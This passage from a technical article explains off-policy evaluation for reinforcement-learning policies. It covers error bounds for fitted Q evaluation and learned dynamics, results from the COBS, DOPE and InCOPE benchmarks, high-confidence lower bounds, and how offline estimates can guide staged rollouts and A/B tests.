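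The method doesn't help when different histories never lead to the same situation. A language model's situation is the entire conversation so far, and two different conversations remain different however they continue. Each situation therefore has only one history, and its weight is again the full product of the per-step probability ratios.

### Fitted Q evaluation: where the error comes from

FQE avoids these products, but it has to predict rewards in situations that may be rare in the log. Write $\hat Q_h$ for the function it learns for step $h$, and let $e_h$ be the regression error at that step, the difference between $\hat Q_h$ and the true average of the reward plus $\hat Q_{h+1}$. The error in the estimated value is then exactly

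$$\hat V - V(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e_h(x_h,a_h)\big].$$

The average is over the situations and actions that the target policy would produce, while the regression keeps errors small on those in the log. Suppose the target policy produces no combination more than $C$ times as often as the log contains it. The mean squared error can then be at most $C$ times as large for the target policy as on the log, so

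$$|\hat V - V(\pi)| \le H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the root mean squared regression error on the log. Researchers call $C$ the concentrability coefficient. In the example with two situations it is $0.81/0.25 = 3.24$, so over ten steps a regression error of 0.05 could become an error of up to 0.9 in the total reward.

When rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the regression error has roughly two parts:

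$$\varepsilon \approx \varepsilon_{\text{misfit}} + H\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}},$$

where $D$ measures the complexity of the model. The factor $H$ appears because the model predicts a total that can be as large as $H$. A hundred times as much data cuts the second part to a tenth and leaves the first unchanged. A more flexible model reduces the misfit but increases $D$.

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, finds a similar pattern across guarantees for learned policies. The number of episodes needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is roughly

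$$N \approx \text{coverage} \times \text{complexity} \times \text{a power of } H \times \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Most of these guarantees assume no misfit. Steier lists the combined effect of misfit, limited data and poor coverage as an open problem and warns that applying guarantees for linear models to the features of an arbitrary neural network can create false confidence.

The misfit is zero only if the model can represent the true $Q$-function and every target used in training, including targets built from its own imperfect predictions.

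### Learned dynamics and the square of the horizon

A learned dynamics model has a different way of accumulating error. Suppose its predicted probabilities for the next situation are off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, meaning that an imagined episode and a real one can be matched so that they part ways with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ per step. By step $t$, they have parted with a probability of at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward function is known, the error in the total is at most

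$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(t-1)\,\varepsilon = \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

With a one-step error of 0.1%, the total over ten steps is off by at most 0.045 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps it can be off by almost 5 out of 100, so making the episode ten times as long raises the limit on the error 110-fold.

This is a worst case, since errors can cancel and a robot that drifts off course in a simulation may recover. But the model's one-step error must be small where the target policy goes. If the model's average error is 0.1% on the log and the target policy visits some combinations 3.24 times as often as they appear in the log, the model's average error under that policy could be 0.32%.

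Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH-OPE*, try to reduce the accumulation of error by generating several steps at once. They train a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, on short pieces of logged episodes. To evaluate a policy, they steer the model towards actions that this policy is more likely to take than the logging policy is, then join the generated pieces end to end.

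The length of a piece is a trade-off, because single steps lead to the errors of an ordinary dynamics model and whole episodes lead to the exponential growth of importance weighting. If $\kappa$ is the largest possible importance weight at one step, the error bound for pieces of length $k$ contains $\kappa^k$ instead of $\kappa^H$. With $\kappa = 1.8$, as in the 90% example, that is about 110 for eight steps and $6 \times 10^{12}$ for 50 steps. Pieces of eight steps worked best in Goli and colleagues' tests.

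### When the log is not enough

All these bounds become useless when the target policy takes actions that the log lacks. Suppose it takes such an action on 1% of steps, and anything could happen afterwards. About 40% of 50-step episodes would then contain one. If each episode either succeeds or fails, the log can't narrow the policy's success rate to a range of less than about 40 percentage points without further assumptions.

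An action can also have support and still be missing from a finite log. If the logging policy chooses an action with probability 1 in 1,000, a log of 500 records has about a 61% chance of containing no examples of it.

Assuming a form for the value function can fill such gaps. If reward rises in a straight line with the size of a bonus, the responses to 5 and 6 cents are enough to calculate the response to 7. This can work well for a single decision. But Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that the same approach can require an impossible amount of data over many steps, even when the assumption is exactly true.

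If the $Q$-function of every policy is a weighted sum of known features, and the log covers all the features as evenly as possible, ordinary regression would succeed with one decision. Under the same assumptions, but with $H$ decisions and $d$ features, some problems require on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples for any estimator.

A version of their example with eight features and 20 steps shows how this happens.

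1. At each step there are four ordinary situations, which the log covers evenly, and a fifth that it never contains.
2. The fifth situation's features are such that a linear $Q$-function must give it twice the value of an ordinary one.
3. From an ordinary situation, one of the two actions leads to the fifth situation at the next step. The value of that action therefore doubles with each step back from the end.
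4. The only informative rewards in the log come at the last step. They are +1 or −1, with an average of either zero or about one in a million.
5. After 20 doublings, that tiny difference decides whether the target policy, which starts in the fifth situation, has a value of 0 or 1.

An analyst needs about a trillion samples to detect an average reward of one millionth when each reward is +1 or −1. The linear form makes it possible in principle to learn the value of a situation missing from the data, but it also magnifies every error in the estimate.

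Wang and colleagues identify two conditions, either of which can limit how fast the error grows with the horizon. The first is that the model satisfies the stricter condition on training targets and the log covers all the features. The amount of data needed then grows only as a power of the horizon. The second is that the distribution shifts only slightly at each step. Their bound on the squared error of a linear form of FQE contains the product $C_1 C_2 \cdots C_H$, where each $C_h$ measures how much further the features reach after one more step under the target policy than in the log. Over 50 steps, this product is about 1.6 if every $C_h$ is 1.01 and about 117 if every $C_h$ is 1.1.

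It therefore helps to know which errors a longer log would reduce.

| Source of error | Does more of the same log help? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven importance weights | Yes, but only $n/(1+\chi^2)$ records count | A closer target policy, or weighting situations |
| Noise in a reward or $Q$ model | Yes | A simpler model |
| Model misfit | No | A more flexible model |
| A fixed cap on the weights | No | A higher cap, or a correction for the lost reward |
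| Actions without support | No | New data that include those actions |
| Hidden confounding | No | Randomised actions, or recording what was missing |
| Drift after the log ends | No | More recent data |

This distinction affects the choice of estimator. Suppose a target policy succeeds in half of its episodes, and a direct method misses that rate by 2 percentage points because of model misfit. In the ten-step, 90% example, a self-normalised weighted estimate has a standard error of about 6 points with 10,000 episodes, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 88,000. With 50 steps, it would take about 35 trillion episodes, so the direct method is the better choice even though more data would not remove its bias.

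### Horizon and policy mismatch in COBS

Voloshin and colleagues built the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite (COBS) to vary such factors separately. It has eight simulated environments, ranging from small graphs with episodes of a few steps to the Atari racing game Enduro, with episodes of 1,000 steps. The researchers found each target policy's true value by running it 10,000 times, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. Every policy in the suite has some chance of taking each action, so the results don't cover missing support.

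One experiment compared the effects of longer episodes and larger policy differences on the accuracy of off-policy estimates. Starting from short episodes and similar policies, the researchers changed one factor at a time, choosing the changes so that both gave the same $\kappa^H$, the largest importance weight an episode could have. The estimates became ten times less accurate with longer episodes and 100 times less accurate with more different policies.

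The chi-square formula may explain this. With an evenly split log and two actions, the mean squared weight grows by a factor of $1+(\kappa-1)^2$ per step. Twelve steps with $\kappa = 1.2$ and four steps with $\kappa = 1.73$ both have a largest possible weight of about 8.9, but the mean squared weight is 1.6 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. Settings matched by their largest weight can therefore differ in difficulty. This example is invented, and the gap in COBS may have other causes.

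No estimator was consistently the best. The most reliable was MAGIC, a hybrid that uses a doubly robust estimate for the first part of an episode and a direct one, here FQE, for the rest. Its error was within 10% of the best method's in 30% of conditions, compared with 24% for FQE alone and 19% for a method that weights situations.

Weighting situations did much better than weighting histories in long episodes, as the theory predicts. It was harder to use with camera-like images because it required choosing how to measure the similarity of two images. Learned dynamics models worked well in small environments with plenty of data but were among the worst direct methods in complex ones. In Enduro, no direct method convincingly beat averaging the rewards in the log, which ignores the target policy.

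Doubly robust methods also lost their advantage when the environment was random or the policies were very different. Their importance weights added noise, and plain direct methods were often more accurate. Doubly robust methods helped most when the model lacked important information about the situation.

### Ranking policies in DOPE

COBS measures errors in value estimates. Fu and colleagues designed Deep Off-Policy Evaluation (DOPE) to also measure how well methods rank and select policies. For each simulated control task, DOPE provides 10 to 96 target policies, whose true values come from at least 1,000 episodes each.

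Half of the benchmark is designed to favour off-policy evaluation. Its logs come from agents that were still learning, so they include many kinds of success and failure, and the target policies learned from those same logs. In the other half, the logs come from sources such as human demonstrations, random behaviour and partly trained agents, while the target policies learned separately by trial and error. Fu and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.69 for the favourable half and 0.25 for the other. The tasks also differ between the halves, so distribution shift may not account for the whole gap.

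In the favourable half, FQE and learned dynamics models beat all the weighting methods, including two that weight situations and actions instead of histories. When they failed, FQE greatly overestimated weak policies, while the dynamics model gave every policy a similar value.

On the harder half of the tasks, importance weighting ranked policies better than FQE, although its errors were larger. No method estimated values well in a maze task with a four-legged robot, but only importance weighting had a rank correlation consistently above zero. This may be because weighting favours logged episodes that resemble the target policy's behaviour. That may be enough to distinguish a policy that behaves like the successful episodes from one that behaves like the failed ones, even if a few episodes supply nearly all the weight.

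FQE can also diverge, meaning that its error keeps growing as training continues. *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) reports this on two of DOPE's simulated walking tasks. Errors in situations that the data covers poorly can feed into the next round of training and grow. The paper's new method, which first learns which situations and actions are alike, remained stable.

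### Results from 2025 and 2026

Goli and colleagues compared STITCH-OPE with six other estimators on three DOPE tasks, each with ten target policies and episodes of 768 steps. The table shows rank correlations for five of the seven estimators.

| Estimator | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| STITCH-OPE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Learned one-step dynamics | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Weighting situations and actions | −0.09 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
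| Importance weighting | −0.06 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| FQE | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.03 |

STITCH-OPE is the only method that ranked policies fairly well on all three tasks. The order of the other methods changed from task to task, so a good result on one task would not have reliably predicted a good result on the next.

They also varied the episode length on Hopper from 128 to 1,000 steps, and every method's error grew. If the reported logarithms of the errors are natural ones, importance weighting's error rose about 20-fold, STITCH-OPE's 15-fold and the one-step dynamics model's 11-fold. Part of this growth is because longer episodes have more reward to estimate. With the discount they used, 1,000 steps carry about five times as much total weight as 128. The remaining growth is far from exponential even for importance weighting, perhaps because an estimate that already contains almost no information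 can't get much worse. STITCH-OPE had the smallest error at every length.

Another approach uses knowledge from other problems. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a neural network called InCOPE on thousands of artificial decision problems whose answers they could calculate exactly. Given a new log and a target policy, it predicts the policy's value without further training. They tested it on 6,700 pairs of logs and policies in four simulated settings, with only 4 to 160 episodes per log. The table shows average absolute errors for versions of InCOPE trained separately for each setting.

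| | Grid navigation | Tumour treatment | Vehicle dispatch | Sepsis simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCOPE | 0.765 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.065 |
| Per-decision weighting | 1.519 | 1.229 | 0.566 | 0.199 |
| Learned dynamics | 0.953 | 1.686 | 1.368 | 0.211 |
| FQE | 0.982 | 2.329 | 13.248 | 0.467 |

InCOPE's errors were 20% to 67% below those of the best conventional method in each setting. With so few episodes, self-normalised weighting beat FQE in three of the four settings, whereas FQE did better in the favourable half of DOPE. FQE probably did worse here because many combinations of situation and action were missing from the data and it had no good way to estimate their value.

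As Yu and colleagues increased the difference between the logging and target policies, InCOPE's advantage became clearer in grid navigation and tumour treatment. At the largest difference, it had the lowest error in all four settings. In vehicle dispatch, a learned dynamics model had almost as low an error once the log reached 24 episodes.

Much of InCOPE's accuracy comes from its training. Yu and colleagues also trained a version that was given only the target policy and basic facts about the task, without the log. On a separate test set, the error in grid navigation was 0.785 with the log and 0.812 without it. In the sepsis simulation, it was 0.072 with the log and 0.093 without it, which was still less than half the error of any conventional method in the main test. The log made a much larger difference in vehicle dispatch, where the error was 0.323 with it and 1.054 without it.

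The accuracy of an estimator like this depends on how closely its training problems resemble the real one. When the researchers replaced the rewards in the training problems with random numbers, its error on tumour treatment rose from 0.66 to 3.83, higher than that of any conventional method in the main test. An analyst working from a real log would not have the true values needed to detect such a mismatch.

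## When logged data can justify deployment

An off-policy estimate can inform four kinds of decision: discarding a candidate, choosing what to test online, starting a limited rollout, and deploying to everyone without a test. Each decision requires different evidence because getting it wrong has different consequences.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Discard a candidate | An upper confidence bound on its value that lies below the current policy's value | The organisation loses an improvement |
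| Choose what to test online | A ranking method that has agreed with past online results | A test slot goes to waste |
| Start a limited rollout | Good grounds for ruling out a large loss or serious harm | A few people get a worse policy for a short time |
| Deploy without a test | A lower confidence bound above the current policy's value, and evidence that the bound's assumptions hold | Everyone gets a worse policy, with no control group to reveal it |

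A low estimate alone isn't a good reason to discard a candidate. The estimate may be low only because the log lacks the candidate's new actions or, as at Criteo, because capping the weights removed part of the reward from those actions. An upper bound calculated from the same capped weights would also be too low, so a team should treat such a candidate as unevaluated rather than bad.

### What each mistake costs

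*Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024) cites reports from large technology companies that only 10–20% of their ideas succeed. Filtering candidates offline can therefore save many A/B tests, but wrongly discarding an improvement is usually worse than running a failed test.

Suppose an improvement would raise a website's revenue by 1% for a year. Discarding it costs 1% of 52 weeks' revenue, or about half a week's revenue. A candidate that lowers revenue by 1% and runs for two weeks on a tenth of users costs 0.002 weeks' revenue, which is 260 times less. If $G$ is the gain from finding a good policy, $L$ the loss from trying a bad one and $p$ the probability that the candidate is good, a test is worthwhile when

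$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Here that is about 0.4%, so almost any idea would be worth testing if tests had no other downside. But they also use engineers' time and a limited number of test slots, which is the main reason to filter ideas at all.

The order reverses when a bad policy can injure someone. Suppose a company could save $100,000 by trying a new warehouse robot policy now instead of after six more months of checks. A bad policy would injure a worker, which the company counts as a $10 million loss. The policy would need a 99% chance of being good to justify trying it now. Putting a fence around the robot might reduce the possible loss to $10,000, and a 9% chance would be enough. The insulin trials in Shanghai applied the same principle by letting doctors reject any dose.

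Rejecting a good medical policy can also lead to deaths if nobody reconsiders it. The case for caution is strongest when the rejection is temporary, because a team can return to the policy with more evidence but can't undo a death caused by deploying a harmful one.

### A lower bound on value

Researchers checked whether the lower confidence bound on the value of some of the sepsis policies exceeded the value of current practice. High-confidence evaluation requires a policy to pass such a test before deployment and uses a bound that doesn't assume normally distributed errors.

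Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived a bound for importance-weighted data. Let $X_i$ be the weighted reward of record or episode $i$, on a scale where rewards are never negative. Choose a cap $c$, replace each $X_i$ by $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$, and let $\bar Y$ and $S^2$ be the average and sample variance of the results. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

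$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar Y \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The first deduction allows for variation in the data, and the second for large values that the log may have missed by chance. Capping lowers the average, which ruined some estimates at Criteo and Spotify, but it can't make a lower bound invalid.

Without a cap, the second deduction can be very large. In a simulated task where a car must climb a hill, the largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest among 100,000 episodes was about 316. An earlier bound of this type gave roughly −130,000 for a value known to lie between 0 and 1. With a cap of around 100, the 95% lower bound was 0.154, close to the estimate of 0.191. Thomas and colleagues chose the cap using a twentieth of the episodes and calculated the bound from the rest, because using the same data for both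 would invalidate the guarantee.

In the first worked example, the target policy always showed item B and had an estimated click rate of 8%. Every showing of B had a weight of 10, so capping weights at 10 changes nothing. The table gives the 95% lower bound for larger logs, assuming the estimate stays at 8%.

| Records | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −8.3% |
| 10,000 | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 7.1% |

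If the current policy's click rate is known to be 6%, the bound exceeds that rate at about 22,000 records. A standard bound that assumes normally distributed errors would exceed it at about 5,400, but that assumption can be inaccurate when a few large weights dominate.

Thomas and colleagues also tried the method on an advertising simulator fitted to a large company's data. The current policy earned 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086, a gain of 12%. With two million episodes, the lower bound was 0.077, which guaranteed an improvement of less than 1%. With five million, it rose to 0.0803, a guaranteed gain of 5%. The new policy passed, but the test used a very large log and a simulator in which past and future customers behaved alike.

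Approximate bounds need less data than strict ones. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, compared a strict bound with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. On artificial data with a long upper tail, the strict bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials, although the chosen confidence level allowed a 5% error rate. The bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time. It needs less data because it does not avoid errors that the confidence level permits, but it has no strict guarantee and can exceed the chosen error rate on other data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) also gives up a strict guarantee to use less data, and computes its approximate bounds with learned models of the dynamics.

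Even the strict guarantee fails if the propensities are wrong, the episodes aren't independent, or users change after the log ends. It also fails under hidden confounding, unless the analyst uses sensitivity analysis to calculate the bound for the worst confounding they consider plausible.

Missing support is less dangerous for this bound than for the self-normalised estimates in the sepsis studies, because the bound counts missing rewards as zero. In the invented sepsis example, the self-normalised estimate of survival was 95% for the policy that never treated severe cases, but its true survival was 82%. With a reward of 1 for survival, plain weighting gives 76%, which is below the 88% under the doctors' policy, so the dangerous policy would fail the test.

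### The winner's estimate is too high

Suppose a team scores 20 equally good candidates, and the scores have independent errors that average zero, with a standard error of one point. The highest of the 20 errors will average 1.9 points. If the candidates are all as good as the current policy, a team that picks the highest-scoring one will on average expect a gain of nearly two points, but deploying it will bring no gain. With 100 candidates, the overestimate would average 2.5 points.

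Estimates from the same log share much of their error, which reduces the upward bias in the highest estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the highest of 20 estimates is about 0.6 points too high on average.

Suppose a team requires each of 20 candidates to pass a 95% lower bound. If none is better than the current policy and their errors are independent, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The team could make the test strict enough for 20 attempts by placing each bound 2.8 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.6.

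Testing a policy on data that wasn't used to choose it is often a better remedy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the episodes to find one candidate and the rest for a single safety test. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". Testing on four fifths of the log instead of all of it makes the standard error about 12% larger, so the bound lies 1.8 full-log standard errors below the estimate. The drawback is that the team has to choose its candidate using much less data.

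The protection also weakens with each additional round. The 2015 paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over any number of rounds at no more than $2\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. At 5% per round, the corrected limit after ten rounds is 50%, compared with 10% under the original formula.

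Another remedy is to pull the estimates towards their average. If the candidates' true values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and each estimate has standard error $e$, a corrected estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{corrected}} = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\hat V - m).$$

With $s = 0.5$ points and $e = 1$, the correction leaves a fifth of each apparent difference. The top candidate of 20 would typically look 2.1 points better than average before the correction and 0.4 points better after it. That candidate may still be the best choice, but the corrected figure is the one to compare with the cost of a launch. Past launches can help estimate $s$, provided the new candidates resemble the old ones.

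When a team plans to test a shortlist instead of launching one winner, it should also consider how bad the worst policy on the list might be. Kiyohara and colleagues proposed a score for this, called SharpeRatio@k after a measure used in finance. It takes the $k$ policies that an estimator ranks highest and compares their true values with that of the logging policy:

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{best value among the } k \;-\; \text{logging policy's value}}{\text{standard deviation of the } k \text{ values}}.$$

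Suppose the logging policy's value is 6. A shortlist with values of 7, 8 and 9 scores 3.7, while one with values of 3, 8 and 10 scores only 1.4, because finding the policy worth 10 involves trying the one worth 3. Calculating the score requires the true values, so it is useful for choosing an estimator in a backtest, but not for judging a new shortlist. The score can also favor policies that barely improve on the logging policy. A shortlist with values of 6.1, 6.1 and 6.2 scores 4.2, the highest of the three.

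### Why a good average says little about rare harm

Suppose a new policy raises the average reward from 0.80 to 0.82, even though it loses 10 points in one of every 1,000 episodes. These losses lower the average by only 0.01, so an estimate of the average would favour the new policy. If each loss represents a serious injury, the team needs to estimate the frequency of injuries separately and set a limit on it that applies regardless of gains in other episodes.

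An absence of harm in the log is weak evidence. If $n$ independent trials show no harm, the 95% upper limit on its rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The ten-step example in the last section had 10,000 logged episodes but an effective sample size of only 71. Even if none of those episodes involved harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 4%. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the team would need an effective sample size of 30,000, or about 4.2 million logged episodes.

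These are only rough guides, because uneven weights can leave more risk undetected than the effective sample size indicates. In that example, the target policy takes the first action at every step in 35% of its episodes, but only about ten logged episodes do so. If harm occurs only after ten such actions in a row, only those ten episodes are relevant. Even if none of them shows harm, the rate of harm in such episodes could still be as high as 26%, or 9% of all the target policy's episodes.

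### Preparing a candidate for its first test

The first step, long before there is a candidate policy, is to have the production system store each action's propensity when it acts, along with the information it used. Schultzberg and Ottens recommend checking these records by running the production model on old requests and comparing its results with what users received. If they differ, the records may be missing a business rule or a model update.

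Next, the team should check support and the effective sample size. Steier suggests a minimum effective sample size of 200 at every step and a limit of 30 on the 99th percentile of the weights. These are practical defaults, not theoretical results. With an effective sample size of 200, an estimated success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That may be enough to rule out a disastrous policy, but showing a one-point improvement over a known rate would take an effective sample size of about 6,800. Steier's procedure also caps the weights before measuring how uneven they are, so the team should check the uncapped weights too.

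A backtest on past launches can reveal errors that a confidence interval leaves out. Suppose the estimates for 20 earlier launches were 0.5 points too high on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of one point. A new candidate has an estimated uplift of 2 points with a standard error of 0.4. Its ordinary 95% lower bound is about 1.3 points, which looks safe. A bound based on the past errors is

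$$2 - 0.5 - 1.73 \times 1 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{20}} \approx -0.3,$$

where 1.73 is the multiplier for 20 launches. The candidate should therefore go to an A/B test, not straight to deployment.

Keeping the new policy close to the logged one limits the damage if the estimate is wrong. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues do this by mixing the two:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a|x) = \alpha\,\pi(a|x) + (1-\alpha)\,\mu(a|x).$$

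With $\alpha = 0.5$, an action that the current policy takes 40% of the time will be taken between 20% and 70% of the time under the mixture. For a single decision, mixing multiplies the chi-square divergence by $\alpha^2$, which raises the effective sample size from 100 to 308 in the first worked example. But mixing also halves the uplift, so a paired comparison is no better at telling whether the change is an improvement. If the change is a mistake, the loss is half as large, and over many steps the weights grow more slowly.

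Where the logged data are sparse, the learned policy should leave the decision to the current policy or a person. In Steier's example, a policy for a 10-by-10 grid was evaluated on 5,000 episodes of random movement and failed the check because the effective sample size was only 74. Adding 200 episodes in which the policy itself ran, with some random variation, raised that figure to 312, and the policy passed. Collecting those episodes amounted to a small online trial, which a hospital could not run so freely. It could instead randomly vary its current treatments among options that doctors consider equally acceptable.

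*Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang et al., 2021) describes a simpler version of this process at Microsoft. The bot's policy for clarifying a user's question chose its responses partly at random, and the system logged their probabilities. A new version could enter an A/B test only if its self-normalised estimate was higher than the logging policy's and had low variance. Microsoft then used the A/B test to decide whether to launch it. In the first test of a new type of policy, the share of survey responses that reported a solved problem was 12% higher than under the old policy.

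### Rolling out in stages

A staged rollout limits how many people a bad policy can affect before someone notices. Suppose a policy seriously harms 1% of users. If the first stage has 300 users, there is a 95% chance of at least one case, and about three on average. Launching to a million users at once would harm about 10,000.

If none of the first 300 users is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1%. A harm-free stage of 3,000 users lowers that limit to 0.1%, and one of 30,000 lowers it to 0.01%. The team can use these figures to decide how large each stage should be and what results it needs before starting the next. If a harm takes a month to appear, each stage also has to last more than a month.

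Repeatedly checking the results raises the risk of a false alarm. A team that runs an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points would find a difference between two identical policies about 19% of the time. Sequential tests adjust for this, so the team can check throughout the rollout and stop when the evidence of harm is strong enough. Schultzberg and Ottens recommend sequential tests for detecting harm but warn against measuring a gain from a test that stopped early, because stopping at the first significant result tends to overestimate the effect.

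Small A/B tests have the same problem. If the true gain equals one standard error, the tests that find a significant gain overestimate it by a factor of about 2.5 on average. A company that checks its offline estimates only against successful launches may therefore blame the estimator for an error in the A/B tests.

Monitoring should continue after the rollout ends. After an A/B test showed gains in user engagement and self-service, Microsoft launched an automatically updating policy to recommend help topics in Windows. It had not formally evaluated this policy offline. A small share of users kept getting the old, hand-written lists, and over time the comparison showed the new policy doing worse at its main goal, solving people's problems. Sajeev and colleagues changed how it scored topics and launched a replacement. The same kind of monitoring later showed a 2.4% improvement over the old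 lists.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A robotics team may be able to run 10,000 simulated trials but only 100 real ones. It can combine them by running the 100 real trials in the simulator too, from the same starting scenes, and measuring how far off the simulated results are. If $f$ is 1 for a simulated success and $y$ is 1 for a real one, the combined estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i),$$

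with $N$ simulated trials and $n$ pairs. This has the same structure as a doubly robust estimate, with the simulator in place of the reward model. It removes the simulator's average error if the real trials are a random sample of the scenes that matter.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 70% of the 10,000 simulated trials. In the 100 pairs, it succeeds 71 times in simulation and 52 times in reality, so the combined estimate is $70 - 19 = 51$%. If 21 of the simulated successes were real failures and two of the simulated failures were real successes, the standard error is 4.4 points, compared with 5.0 for the real trials alone. The simulator has made 100 real trials worth about 127. (Giving the simulated results less weight in both parts of the formula could raise this to about 150.)

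A better simulator helps far more. If the simulated and real results differ in only five of the 100 pairs, four in one direction and one in the other, the 100 real trials are as informative as about 480 would be without the simulator. The gain depends on how often the simulator correctly predicts the outcome of an individual trial. A high correlation between policies' average success rates, like those in the world-model studies, doesn't show how often it does.

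The team should not also use the 100 real trials to train or tune the simulator, because that would make it look more accurate than it is. The trials can correct an average but may miss rare failures. Even if none of them causes an injury, the injury rate could be about 3%.

### Shorter A/B tests when policies overlap

A policy close to the current one is also easier to test online. The overlap-based estimates from Sakhi and colleagues and from Jeunen give little weight to actions that the new and current policies are about equally likely to take.

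Suppose two deterministic policies agree on 80% of visits, and users are split evenly. An ordinary A/B test gives every visit a weight of 2 or −2. The overlap-based estimate assigns zero weight to visits where the policies agree and leaves the other weights unchanged. If outcomes are equally noisy in both groups, the variance falls to about a fifth, and a test that needed five weeks of traffic would need one. Schultzberg and Ottens still advise running for at least a week, since the effect may depend on the day.

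This saving assumes that one visit doesn't affect the next and that the team knows both policies' action probabilities.

Jeunen also found that an even split of users isn't always the most efficient. In one simulation, the current policy chose a single action 95% of the time, while the new one spread half of its choices evenly over 100 actions. Giving the new policy 81% of the traffic reduced the variance by about 18% compared with an even split. That could be reasonable for a harmless website change, but a staged rollout is meant to avoid giving an untested policy to most users, so a team worried about harm should accept a slower test.

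### Filter or gate?

Schultzberg and Ottens argue that offline results should mainly be used to reject poor candidates. A candidate should score well on old data, but people's reactions to new recommendations remain unknown until they see them. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* takes a similar view of policies that keep learning after launch. An estimate for a fixed rule may help screen these policies even if it doesn't correctly predict how they will rank online.

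Both Thomas and colleagues and Steier give offline evaluation a larger role. In their view, a sufficiently strong lower bound on a new policy's performance can justify running it, and deployment should depend on passing explicit checks. This usefully forces a team to state in advance how much risk it will accept. But their evidence comes from theory, simulators and illustrative examples, in which the assumptions largely hold by design.

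The assumptions behind off-policy evaluation are easiest to meet where it is least needed. A website that can randomise its actions can usually also run an A/B test. A hospital has a greater need for a reliable estimate before trying a policy, but it can rarely rule out hidden confounding. A poor result is therefore a good reason for the hospital not to proceed, but even a good result can at most support a closely supervised trial.

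Deploying without a prior A/B test is easiest to justify when the change is small and reversible, the system has a long, recent log of randomised actions, and past off-policy estimates for it have usually been accurate. Such a log can sometimes give a more precise estimate of a tiny difference between similar policies than a short A/B test. Even then, keeping a few percent of users on the old policy has little downside and lets the company find out if the estimate was wrong.
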